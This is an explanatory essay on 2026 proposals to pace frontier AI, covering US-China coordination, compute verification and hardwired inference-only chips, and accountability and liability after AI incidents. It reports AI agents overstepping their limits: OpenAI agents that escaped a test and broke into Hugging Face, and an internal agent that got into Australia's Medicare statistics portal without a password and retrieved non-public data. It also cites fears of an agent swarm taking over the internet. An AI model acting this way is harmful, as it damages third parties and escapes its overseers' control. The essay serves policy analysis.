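On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). They wanted the ability to slow down, but did not ask anyone to do so yet. More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed by the next day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Willison gives a later count of 1,324, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

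OpenAI supported the idea as a company. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that AI might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. The week before, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said that developers might have to slow down so that society could prepare.

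Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September, arguing for slowing down because AI was now helping to build its successors and because the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". Amodei feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. Amodei proposed that companies let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits, and that governments then try to coordinate with China. Pacing in this sense means that developers keep training models but take longer to make each one safe.

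Altman agreed within hours and made the same promise about evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, also includes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who agreed. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips they all depend on, disagreed. Three days later he told a conference, "Run as fast as you can," according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

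Trump rejected the idea the day after Amodei's essay appeared. He blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*), and thought that winning would itself help with the risks. Someone who believes this is in a prisoner's dilemma, because they expect racing alone to bring a large prize and little danger. Trump also described himself as the only "guardrail" AI needed (The Irish Times, 2026, *Donald Trump says attempts to limit artificial intelligence*). Two weeks later he had dinner with Amodei and still opposed a slowdown (Kitson, 2026, *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development*).

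China's government did not welcome the essay either. Amodei had asked China to cooperate while asking Washington not to sell it powerful AI chips or the machines to make them. A foreign ministry spokesperson said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*). The commerce ministry also objected (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). But Chinese leaders do not dismiss the danger. Xi Jinping has called for a global framework to govern AI, and the head of the Ministry of State Security wants China to speed up building a system for managing AI's security risks.

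Amodei defends the chip controls because he thinks a Chinese lead would be a grave danger, and a large American lead does give American developers more time to be careful. But to China, slowing down under these controls could look like agreeing to stay in second place. If China therefore valued a joint slowdown at less than 3, rather than at 4, racing would be its best choice in either game, however trustworthy the Americans were.

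When Trump and Xi met in Washington later in September, they agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

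Some people distrust the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed slowing it. Karpf argues that the industry should not be left to regulate itself. A leader gives up less than its rivals if everyone slows down equally. That is a reason for a public body to set the pace, but it is not evidence that the current pace is safe. Amodei also wants governments to require much of what he proposes.

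### Whether anyone should go first

In November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. By early December, according to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), he was saying that the United States should pause only if China did too. He called the chance of this "very low" but said "we should try".

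In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) thinks that people dismiss one-sided pauses too easily because they imagine a company stopping for good while its rivals carry on. Irving defends a version in which the company stops work on more capable models, moves the staff to safety research and products, and starts again if nobody follows. Being able to change course early limits what the company can lose. If that raises the value of pacing alone in the stag hunt from 0 to 1, the company should pace once its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to join in. An actual pause also gives the rival better evidence than a promise would.

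In a prisoner's dilemma this would not be enough, since the rival would still gain by racing. Irving also admits that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were following, and that companies seldom act on such evidence. A rival that has postponed a release might be slowing down on purpose, or might just have a bug to fix.

An older proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, avoids some of this ambiguity by having developers agree on the trigger beforehand. When a model fails certain tests for dangerous abilities, its developer stops related work and notifies the others, who also stop until they have adequate precautions. If the companies had adopted such a scheme before July, OpenAI's competitors might have had to stop similar work after the Hugging Face break-in. But the scheme depends on each company reporting its own failures, and the most dangerous company would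 have the most to lose by doing so.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, wants the United States to go first to open negotiations. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier,” Part 2*, Lifland (2026) proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to convince China that it is serious. If China still seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

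Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long safety research will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and the American lead might provide some of that time. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, longer than any lead would last, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts that AI will go well if everyone does their job, but hardly argues for it. Nobody can measure how much safety research remains, but if Lifland might be right, relying on the lead alone would be unwise.

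Several observers expect governments to cooperate only after something has gone badly wrong. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, considers cooperation unlikely before a major incident, and a scenario in josefely's *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (2026) begins just after one. This makes sense, because an incident can raise a player's estimate of the danger enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The Hugging Face break-in seems to have had a similar effect on Altman and Amodei. It did not have that effect on Trump, and a worse incident might come too late to be useful.

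### How rivals could check on each other

Inspection can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose that racing alone pays 5, but that inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability q, after which both players race and get 2. Racing alone is then worth

5(1 − q) + 2q = 5 − 3q

on average. This is less than 4 when q is more than one third, so inspectors don't have to be perfect. When q is two thirds, racing alone is worth 3, exactly as in the stag hunt. Inspection also protects the player that paces, who now gets 1.33 on average against a cheat instead of 0. As a result, pacing becomes the better choice once the rival is more than 40 per cent likely to pace, compared with 67 per cent in the original stag hunt.

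How soon cheating must be detected depends on how quickly the cheat could do something dangerous. *AI breakout time* borrows an idea from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, breakout time is how long a country would need to pass the forbidden level of ability after it started to cheat. Monthly inspections would be adequate if that took a year but too infrequent if it took two weeks.

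Governments would also have to agree on what level of AI capability to forbid. They could freeze every company where it is now, which would keep China behind, or let the others catch up with the leader before stopping, which would end the United States' advantage. The two governments would clearly prefer different options, so this may be harder to negotiate than the inspections.

Amodei's first step is to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside the banks. The evaluators could check whether a company was keeping its promises and examine how it trained its models as well as the finished product. Slower development would be very hard to verify without them, because outsiders can't see whether a company has taken enough time over safety. But evaluators can only inspect the projects they know about.

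Inspectors would search for secret projects by looking for computing power. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a system based on a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Governments would move all large groups of AI chips into declared data centres and track every new chip from the factory to one of these centres. Monitoring devices would confirm that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training. The treaty would ban training runs above one threshold. Above a lower threshold, an international authority would monitor runs, and developers could use only approved methods. People could keep using existing models.

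*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), named after the kind of chip that most developers use, compares eight such proposals. Most would track chip production and keep a register of where the chips are. Only three would send inspectors into the chip factories, where a dishonest government could most easily divert new chips.

### The hardwired pause

David Krueger, who read the November ballots as a vote for pausing AI, has worked with a team of 26 researchers on a "hardwired pause", a way to stop AI development without relying on trust. As Krueger explains it, manufacturers would stop making chips that can train AI and would instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run finished models but not train new ones. Today's chips can run any model, but the new chips would run only approved ones. Stolen or smuggled chips could still run an approved model, but they could not be used to build a better one.

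The most direct way to make such a chip is to build the model into it. The start-up Taalas has done this with a small version of Llama 3.1, which has 8 billion adjustable values. Its chip produces almost 17,000 word fragments a second, about 48 times as many as Nvidia's chips produce with the same model, according to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026). The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August. Chinese researchers have published another design in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), so engineers in both countries are working on the idea for ordinary commercial reasons. The leading models have far more than 8 billion values, and nobody has yet shown that a manufacturer could build them into chips at a reasonable price.

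A chip that is just better at running models than at training them would not be secure enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that people could probably adapt some existing inference chips for training without much effort. It rates the feasibility of chips that are really unsuited to training as medium, and estimates they would take one to four years. Developers would have plenty of time to train new models in the meantime, unless governments also imposed a temporary ban.

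The first difficulty is that millions of chips that can train AI already exist. Krueger's team estimates that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 per cent of them.

If the world had 20 million such chips, a round number used for illustration, the missing 0.1 per cent would be 20,000. Meta used about 16,000 to train the largest version of Llama 3.1 in 2024. A government that had all the hidden chips and could conceal their electricity use could therefore train a model of that size within months, but it could not keep up with the leading developers of 2026 using those chips alone.

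The hidden chips could become enough to train a forbidden model if training grew more efficient. Suppose they would need nine years at first, but researchers cut the computing required by two-thirds every year. After two years, the same chips could train the model in one. Developers may also learn to spread a training run across many sites, each too small to attract attention. This is why *The Closing Window* proposes restricting research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or improves distributed training. Inspectors would find these restrictions much harder to enforce than a limit on chips.

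Krueger argues that making advanced chips in secret would be extremely difficult because the process is complex. This seems right for an entire secret factory, which would need specialised machines from very few suppliers. A government could more plausibly run an undeclared production line inside a known factory, so an agreement would need inspections of known factories, which most proposals leave out.

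The economic cost is harder to judge. Krueger says the plan would not wreck the American economy, and companies could indeed keep selling the models they have. But investors have paid for data centres because they expected better models, and a hospital that wanted to train a narrow program to find tumours might need a chip that manufacturers no longer made. A chip with a built-in model is normally a risky purchase because better models soon make it outdated. That risk would be much smaller during a pause, since the models would stop changing.

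Inference-only chips would not stop every danger either. Existing agents could still break into computers or help with AI research, even if nobody could train the successors they designed. *The Closing Window* accepts that governments would also have to monitor the running of models if the models themselves were catastrophically dangerous.

Whoever approved the models would have enormous power. They could favour one company's products, reject a model that criticised the government, or deny a rival country the newest one. Some opponents of a pause fear that any institution strong enough to enforce it everywhere could become a permanent tyranny. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) suggests a partial remedy where chips need regular permission to work. Thousands of small security circuits on each chip would check for a valid licence, which could require several parties to agree. If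 every party had to sign, the United States or China could still switch off the other's chips by refusing. If three signatures out of five were enough, no single country could do this, but three allies could.

A model built into a chip needs no further permission to run, so it avoids the risk of a remote shutdown. But it is also very difficult to correct. The owners could make only small adjustments, and if those didn't fix a serious fault in an approved model, they would have to switch the chips off and wait for new ones.

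## Who answers for the results of a choice about AI?

If an approved model had a fault that hurt people, they would want to know who had approved it and who would pay. Someone can be to blame for a bad decision without ever having to answer for it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The actor might be a minister or a company, and the forum a court, a parliament or a regulator.

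People also use "accountability" as a compliment. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, calls this accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism. A company that publishes a frank report on its own failures shows the virtue, but the mechanism exists only if someone outside the company can ask what the report left out and act on the answer.

### The Medicare breach

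On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After trying and failing to get unpublished data from another health agency, the agent found a way to make the Medicare server follow its instructions without a password, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

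| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 29 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials know | 9 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 5 |

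OpenAI was the actor in Bovens's terms, and it had some freedom to choose its forum. Its security team emailed an address where the public reports security flaws at 2.42 am, and nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) relays a Guardian report that OpenAI had used AI to help write the email.

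Once the breach was public, OpenAI gave a fuller account in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The company apologised for the break-in and for its own response, and described working with Australia on future incidents as a way to "take accountability for the situation", which is accountability as a virtue. The mechanism of accountability began to work on 6 October, when OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, answered questions from a parliamentary committee. According to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*, Kwon explained that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Five days earlier, OpenAI and Anthropic had both declined to send executives to a Senate hearing because of the short notice. A parliament can do little about such a refusal when the executives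 live in another country.

Albanese judged the incident "completely unacceptable", although its direct effects were minor. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also found that the government's own procedures, designed for malicious attacks, were not suited to recognising this kind of incident. The review deserves some credit for this, since the government was partly investigating itself. But at first the government published only the 18 recommendations, so outsiders could not check the reasoning behind them.

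The consequences were much weaker than the judgement. In September Albanese said the inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). By November it was clear that OpenAI would not face charges. The government now plans a regulator that could penalise companies for breaking safety rules, refusing independent checks or reporting incidents late, Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported. The legislation is due in 2027, so it will help only with later incidents. OpenAI did suffer bad publicity and has changed how it reports incidents, but its pause in training that September followed a different incident.

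### Many hands and the responsibility gap

Several Australian experts wanted OpenAI prosecuted. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains why that would be difficult. The most relevant offence is unauthorised access to restricted data, which depends on what somebody intended or knew. An AI agent is not a legal person, so in law it cannot intend or know anything. A prosecutor would have to prove that the company or one of its staff had the necessary intention or knowledge, even though the agent's operators may not have directed or foreseen what it did.

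The political theorist Dennis Thompson described part of this difficulty as the "problem of many hands" in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He argued that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. Blaming whoever is in charge may punish someone who knew nothing about the problem, and blaming everyone equally ignores what each person did. Thompson preferred to ask whether each person had helped to cause the result, and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them.

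Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients, at least three of whom died. Programmers had made errors, engineers had removed a mechanical safeguard found in earlier models, and hospital staff had got used to ignoring the machine's obscure error messages. Nissenbaum saw other obstacles to accountability. People accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and companies claim to own their software while refusing liability for what it does.

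A legal system can get around the problem of many hands by treating the company as the actor. Victims then don't need to know which team gave an AI agent too much access and which one failed to watch it. But a fine on the company may have little effect on the people who made the decision. Bot Mutiny reports that Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, thinks it is "almost impossible to fine them enough" and would make the people in charge criminally liable. The Sanders and Casar bill in the United States similarly includes long prison terms.

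When many people contribute to a result, there are too many people to blame, but the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that there may be nobody to blame for what a learning machine does. On his account, people are responsible for a machine's actions only if they can predict and control them. A machine that keeps learning may do things its makers could neither predict nor prevent, and the machine itself cannot be responsible for them.

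One reply is that Matthias asks for too much foresight. On this view, developers are responsible if they know that agents sometimes exceed their instructions and connect one to the internet anyway, even if they can't predict which website it will break into. Dana McKay of RMIT University objects even to the word "misaligned", because developers build these models to overcome obstacles. The reply to Matthias is strong for any breach after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Medicare breach came a month earlier, so the case against OpenAI depends more on what its staff had already seen agents do.

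Another reply is that the law can make people pay for harm without proof that they were at fault. Keepers of dangerous animals have long had to pay for the damage those animals do, however careful they were. That compensates victims, but the philosopher John Danaher pointed out in 2016 that it leaves a "retribution gap", because people also want to punish somebody who deserves it. Robert Sparrow had argued in a 2007 article that nobody could fairly answer for what autonomous weapons do, and concluded that armies should not use them. The lack of anyone to hold responsible is a persuasive reason to reject weapons that kill, but it is too weak a reason to give up a program that sorts invoices.

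PM&C's review suggests a new offence that would avoid much of the problem. It would apply if a model did harm and the company that developed it had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm. Britain created a similar offence for bribery in 2010, and Australia did so for foreign bribery in 2024. Much would depend on the meaning of "reasonable steps". A court can compare a company's precautions against bribery with decades of ordinary practice, but developers have had much less time to settle on standard ways of supervising AI agents.

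### Reporting an incident

Several governments now require developers to report incidents, because a forum can't judge an incident it doesn't know about. In the EU, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents without undue delay. A code of practice that OpenAI has signed allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California allows 15 days after a developer discovers a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law, due to take effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours.

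Suppose that each of these deadlines had applied to the Medicare breach, and that OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August:

| Deadline | Latest date for the report | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 15 August | 57 |
| 5 days | 17 August | 59 |
| 15 days | 27 August | 69 |
| What OpenAI did | 10 September | 83 |

Even the strictest reporting deadline would have left Services Australia unaware of the breach for eight weeks, because most of the delay came before OpenAI found it. OpenAI found it only by going back over billions of training and evaluation runs. If the deadline runs from discovery, a company that avoids looking for breaches never has to report any. A law could also require developers to check their agents' records within a set time, for example a month, which would reduce the delay more than shortening the reporting deadline from 15 days to five.

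The existing laws might not have covered this breach. California's definition of a critical safety incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks. Reports go to the state's emergency office, which has no duty to warn a foreign government. The Australian review recommends considering a wider duty that would cover misaligned behaviour.

The review also suggests protecting developers who report near misses. Pilots in the United States have had a similar scheme since the 1970s. If they promptly report an unintentional mistake, they can usually avoid a penalty, and other pilots learn from it. But a forum that promises not to use a report against a developer gives up some of its power to impose consequences. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a near miss, though not for a break-in that the company kept secret for a month.

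### What regulators and courts can do

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, has been using its existing powers. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported its demands for documents in October 2026. The demands ran to 50 pages for each company and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. On 26 October the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. It said people at other AI companies had received such demands, but did not name them.

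The FTC therefore has a much stronger right to demand an explanation than the Australian parliament had. Its power to judge is narrower, because it has to find that a practice was unfair or deceptive. It could act against a company that advertised its agents as safe while knowing they were not. A break-in at a foreign government's website during a research project fits its remit less well, and whether anyone should build such agents is not a consumer protection question. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first offence under these general powers, but it can order the company to change its conduct and seek fines if the company breaks the order. Even so, Anthropic has warned investors that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes to its models.

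A forum can also misuse its power. Anthropic had told investors that it expected disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thinks the FTC's focus on the company appears to confirm this. The agency could address the suspicion by publishing its reasons for choosing whom to question.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI, as a product. It covers products that companies put on the market from 9 December 2026. To get compensation, an injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. The court can presume the defect if the company withholds evidence, or if a defect is likely and the case is too technically complex for the claimant to prove. This deals fairly well with both the problem of many hands and the responsibility gap, because the claimant doesn't have to find an employee who was at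 fault or a manager who foresaw the defect.

The directive covers only death, injury, damage to property and the loss of personal data files, so it would not help a job applicant whom a program unfairly rejected. It also would not have helped with the Medicare breach, even if it had happened in Europe, because only individuals can claim under the directive and the agent was not a product on the market. The European Commission had proposed a companion law on AI and fault, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

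### Answering for the direction

All these forums deal with harm that has already happened. Genus and Stirling distinguish accountability for past actions from a more democratic kind, in which people who steer innovation have to justify the direction they chose. Someone prioritized that direction over others, even if nobody could foresee the particular harm that would follow from it.

A company that put all its money into agents that replace workers could obey every law and cause no accidents, so a court would have nothing to try. People might still ask why the company had not developed tools that help workers instead, and why the government had subsidised it. Genus and Stirling observe that innovation policymakers usually start with a technology that powerful organisations already favour, then list the problems it might solve. They seldom start with a problem, such as a shortage of nurses,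 and compare ways to solve it. Some researchers whom Genus and Stirling cite think too much accountability is "infantilising" for innovators. Scientists would probably do worse work if a committee questioned every experiment, but a government can explain why it funded one direction over another without supervising laboratories.

How people choose a direction for AI largely determines whether anyone can answer for it. Suppose a parliament authorises tax offices to use AI agents for five years, on condition that staff can still process returns by hand. If the agents start making serious mistakes, citizens can look up who voted for them and why, and check whether the offices met the condition. Now suppose each office instead buys a helpful program, then a better one, and lets its experienced staff retire. After ten years the country depends on the agents just as heavily, but the only recorded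 decisions are purchase orders. This is the drift that Winner described, and no one has to answer for the country's dependence because it was never decided on.

Politicians can have a reason to avoid deciding, because an official who licenses a system will be blamed if it fails, while one who does nothing can blame the company. President Trump's refusal to slow AI development was at least a decision that could be traced to him, and he gave reasons for it. But he cannot run for a third term, so voters can hold only his party accountable. This problem is common with technologies whose effects take years to appear, since the people who approved them may have left office by then. An authorisation with an expiry date helps because somebody still in office has to defend renewing it.

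### When the public carries the loss

Authorisation can also protect a company from lawsuits by the people it harms. In 2008, the US Supreme Court decided that patients generally cannot sue under state law over the design of a medical device that regulators have approved through their strictest procedure.

The best-known case is nuclear power. In March 1957 a study for the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated that a reactor accident could, at worst, kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. Insurers would cover a reactor for no more than $60 million, and companies did not want to build one without protection from larger claims. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that September. Operators had to carry $60 million of insurance, the government would pay up to $500 million more, and nobody would owe anything beyond that. In the worst case victims would therefore have received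 $560 million, or 8 per cent of the property damage alone. Taxpayers would have provided most of it, and the victims would have borne the other $6.44 billion.

A cap also weakens the reason to prevent accidents. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety device costs $100,000 a year and reduces the yearly chance of the worst accident by 1 in 10,000. To society it is worth

0.0001 × $7 billion = $700,000

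a year. To an operator that owes only the first $60 million, it is worth at most $6,000, so the operator would leave it out. The same law came with a remedy for this, because operators needed a federal licence and the regulator could require the device.

Congress later improved the arrangement by replacing the taxpayers' share, from 1975, with a pool funded by reactor owners. Each site now has $500 million of insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, the owners of every reactor in the country must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor. This makes roughly $16 billion available and gives each operator a reason to care how safely the others work. The original act was to last ten years, which had the benefit of making Congress reconsider it regularly. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme for 40 years, which largely removes that benefit.

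Some AI proposals would protect developers while asking for much less in return. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits over mistakes their models make when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use them. Developers would have to publish technical documents about their models and would still be liable for recklessness. This protection is reasonable if the professional can recognise the model's mistakes, but less so as models surpass the expertise of the people who check them.

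A bill introduced in Illinois in 2026, with OpenAI's support, goes further and would shield developers of the most capable models from liability even for disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 people or caused $1 billion of damage. Developers would lose the protection if they had caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly, or had not published safety reports. Price-Anderson guaranteed victims some money in exchange for the cap, and reactors needed a licence, but the Illinois bill includes neither a compensation fund nor a licensing requirement.

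Supporters of a limit can reasonably argue that even unlimited liability is limited in practice, because a bankrupt company cannot pay. Unlimited liability might also drive out small developers, who cannot insure themselves against a disaster. A pool like the later Price-Anderson scheme would address both problems better than immunity would. If five large developers each owed up to $10 billion after an accident at any of them, victims could claim up to $50 billion, and every developer would want to know how the others supervised their agents. A fund would be useless after a catastrophe that left nobody to claim from it, so for that risk a society has to rely on making good decisions beforehand.

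### To whom company leaders answer

A company's chief executive usually answers to the board of directors, which can question and dismiss them. Shareholders normally elect the board. Anthropic's October 2026 filing, made in preparation for selling shares to the public, describes a different arrangement, which Fortune explained in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026). A body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly own the company's stock, elects most of the board. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote. The seven co-founders hold that share through a company of their own, so they can outvote all the other shareholders combined.

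Each founder has promised to give away 80 per cent of their equity and can do so without losing that vote. The founders' control ends only after the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although it can be amended.

A good argument for this structure is that the founders and the trust can hold back a dangerous model even when investors want a quick return. But the same votes would protect founders who wanted to hurry, and the trust would then be the main check on them. The trustees can hold the board to account, but under Anthropic's 2023 design they choose their own successors, and it is hard to find anyone they answer to.

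Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders of a listed company can sue over that balance if together they own 2 per cent of its shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. People who own no shares cannot sue on this ground, even if they are among those the company promised to benefit.

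OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the directors of its business, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware can check whether the foundation keeps to its charitable purpose. Because these officials are elected or publicly appointed, the public has a little more influence there. But formal power over a chief executive may not be enough in a dispute. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, as it was entitled to do. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Within five days Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him had left.
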